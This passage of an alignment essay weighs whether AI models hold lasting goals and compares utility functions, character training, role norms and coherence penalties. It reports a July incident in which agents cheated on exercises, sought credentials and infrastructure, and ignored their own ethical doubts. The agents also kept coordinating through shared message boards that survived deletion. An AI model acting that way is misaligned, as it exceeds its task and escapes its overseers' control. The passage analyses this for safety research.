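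But a goal that lasts only as long as a task can be enough to make an agent seek resources in harmful ways if the task is hard. The agents in the July incident were each trying to pass one exercise, and two thirds of those that METR's analysts examined showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. Yet some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the others. We would expect this from agents that treat staying on as a means, since an agent that wants its group to succeed has no reason to keep running when stopping would help more.

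The group's efforts also continued after individual agents had stopped. Agents whose runs were about to end left what they had learned for others to use. Several agents can therefore pursue an outcome for longer than any one of them exists, provided that they share a record of it. Deleting the record may not stop them. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board in the first days of July, and by 8 July new agents that got stuck had set up another. This suggests that the model had a fairly stable tendency to look for help from other agents when it was stuck. Such a tendency is less than a lasting goal, but it can produce some of the same effects.

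Many harms don't require a goal that outlasts a task, and some require no goal at all.

| Harm | What the system would need |
|---|---|
| It gives a patient dangerously wrong advice | No goal beyond answering, and perhaps not even that |
| It helps a user to commit fraud | A readiness to follow instructions, since the user supplies the goal |
| It cheats on a task and damages other systems in the process | A goal that lasts as long as the task, or a habit |
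| It behaves well in training in order to gain power afterwards | A goal that survives training |
| Its instances work towards one end for months without sharing any records | The same goal in each new instance |

Evidence that a model lacks lasting goals should make us less worried about the last two harms in the table, but not about the others, so developers would be wrong to relax their security because of it. The remedy also depends on whether the model has a lasting goal. If a model cheats out of habit, developers can look for the situations that trigger the habit and retrain the model on them, but a model with a lasting goal may find new ways to pursue it.

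### What alignment methods assume

In one traditional picture of alignment, developers write a utility function that captures what people want, and the system maximises it. This assumes that developers can put the function directly into the system. With a trained network, they can specify only the reward, and the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn that reward. Even a system that pursues exactly what developers specified can go wrong if they specified the wrong thing. OpenAI describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. A complete utility function also settles every trade-off in advance, including those developers might prefer to leave to the user.

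Character training relies less on exact trade-offs. Smolin and Wilder mention it as a way of shaping the mechanisms that produce behaviour, instead of supervising only outputs. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have, and explains why. In it, Anthropic mostly asks for good judgement instead of fixed rules, though it sets a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, as a safeguard in case training has given Claude bad values.

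This approach doesn't require a utility function, and a person of good character can be undecided about many things. But it assumes that one character will be active in nearly all conversations and will guide what the model does as well as how it describes itself. The experiments on personas give us reason to doubt the first assumption. The commitment to oversight, which serves as a safeguard, is also part of the character. If training failed to give Claude good values, it might also have failed to give it this commitment, although a simpler commitment may be easier to teach than good values as a whole.

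The July incident shows how far a model's moral judgements can be from its conduct, though it involved OpenAI's models and so doesn't test Anthropic's constitution. Redwood Research found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, or asked whether it was ethical, and then usually continued. Sometimes their scruples did change what they did. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another refused because this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Some agents declined to take part in the attack at all. Developers who train a character therefore have to test what the model does when acting on its values means giving something up, since stating those values correctly is much easier.

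A third approach is to train a system to follow the norms of its role. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences don't adequately represent human values and that expected utility theory is a poor standard for rational action. They think an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We already hold many people to the standards of their roles. A court interpreter has to translate a witness accurately even if she thinks he is lying, and we can rely on her without knowing which side she wants to win.

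Role norms seem well suited to a system whose desires vary between conversations, because they don't require it to want the same thing in each one. It still needs some stable attitudes or habits, because it has to recognise which role it is in, know what the role requires, and keep following those requirements when someone offers it a different role. Norms can also conflict or leave gaps. An assistant to a hospital manager may have to choose between the manager's instructions and a patient's safety, and people who have negotiated a general standard may disagree about what it implies in that case.

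The agents in July were in some ways very good at following norms, but they followed the wrong ones. They developed rules about who was responsible for what, when others should hold back, and who could veto a plan. In one case, one agent's file disappeared. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the first was supposed to do so. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The first agent later thanked it. Meanwhile, both were helping to cheat on the exercise. One agent wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". It had noticed that its role had changed, but it didn't go back to the old one.

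A system can follow norms reliably and still be unsafe if other agents can change which norms it follows. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Such training would help with both roles and character, since a good character offers little protection if it defers to anyone who sounds confident. A precise utility function wouldn't have this weakness, but an error in it would affect everything the system did.

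### Whether to train for coherence

Developers could add to whatever natural pressure there is towards coherence. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes giving a language model many invented problems, measuring how far its answers depart from conditions in decision theory, and reporting the result as a score or using it as a penalty in training. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only compares the model's answers with one another. Andrews describes the method but doesn't test it on a model.

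The simplest penalty uses Dutch books. It is the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee himself by betting against the model's stated probabilities, when the sizes of his bets add up to at most 1:

L(p) = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − p(Eᵢ)) ]

Here p(Eᵢ) is the probability the model gives to event Eᵢ, and bᵢ is the size of the bookmaker's bet on it, which is negative if he sells the bet to the model. The term 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if Eᵢ happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker chooses the bets that maximize his worst-case result.

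Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a server will fail this week and, when we ask separately, a 60% probability that it won't. For each outcome, the bookmaker sells the model a bet that pays 50 cents, at a price of 30 cents. The model pays 60 cents in total and gets back 50 whatever happens. The bookmaker makes 10 cents on bets with a total size of $1, and no other pair of bets of that total size guarantees him more, so the penalty is 0.1.

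The penalty falls to zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, whether they are 60% and 40%, 50% and 50%, or 99% and 1%. Suppose the server really has a 60% chance of failing. The model's first answer was then correct, and its second was 20 percentage points too high. If training lowers both by the same amount, they become 50% and 50%. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the answers are more accurate overall, as Joyce's theorem would lead us to hope, but the first answer is now worse. A model could also avoid the penalty by answering 50% to every such pair of questions, which would make its answers coherent but useless as forecasts.

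A second penalty applies to spending. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the model spends $10 on two apples and four pears when four apples and two pears would have cost $8. When the prices are swapped, it spends $10 on four apples and two pears, although the first basket would now have cost $8. The model rejects the cheaper basket each time, so no utility function that ranks more fruit higher can fit both choices. The penalty depends on how large a saving we have to ignore to remove the contradiction. Here each rejected basket cost 80% of what the model spent, so the penalty is 0.2.

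The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides money between claims that pay out in different circumstances, and the penalty is zero only if one set of probabilities and one utility function for money would explain all its choices. Andrews notes that a model could have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences but fail to combine them.

Training models to be coherent could plausibly make them more reliable. Andrews would give a model the same problem in several wordings and penalise it for contradictory answers. A coding agent that approves a change when it reads "97% safe" but rejects it when it reads "3% chance of failure" would have to treat both the same way. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues, who found that models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. But Chandak and colleagues, whom he also cites, rewarded a model for correct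 forecasts and found that it also became more consistent, although they hadn't trained it for that. The correlation may therefore exist mainly because better forecasters contradict themselves less. If so, penalising contradictions would improve accuracy less than the correlation suggests.

The penalties wouldn't correct an unintended objective. Andrews says explicitly that a model could satisfy every condition with a terrible utility function. An agent that always ranked passing a test above staying within its task would incur no penalty. Training for coherence might make matters worse. Suppose an agent protects its user's private data only half the time when doing so lowers its score. A penalty for inconsistency would push it to protect the data always or never. If the rest of its training rewards high scores, it may more easily learn never to protect the data.

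Andrews also proposes giving the model a fixed role for each set of problems, such as weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role. This is sensible because different roles can call for different answers. But a model could then pass every test while pursuing a different objective in each role. The tests would also have missed the role that agents took on in July, because nobody had thought of it beforehand.

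The method could still help developers find an unintended objective. If a model's choices fit no utility function, there is no single objective of that kind to look for. Andrews suggests that once a model has passed the tests, researchers could work out which beliefs and utility functions fit its choices. Several would usually fit, for the reasons Baccelli, Armstrong and Mindermann give, so researchers would need other evidence to choose between them. They would also have to remember that the training might have created the pattern they found.

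The case for penalising inconsistency is therefore stronger for beliefs than for preferences. Developers can compare a model's probabilities with what happens, so they can notice if it has become consistent by giving up an accurate answer. They have no such check for preferences. If an agent sometimes protects private data and sometimes doesn't, its developers should decide what they want it to do and reward that directly, instead of penalising the inconsistency and letting training determine which behaviour the agent adopts.
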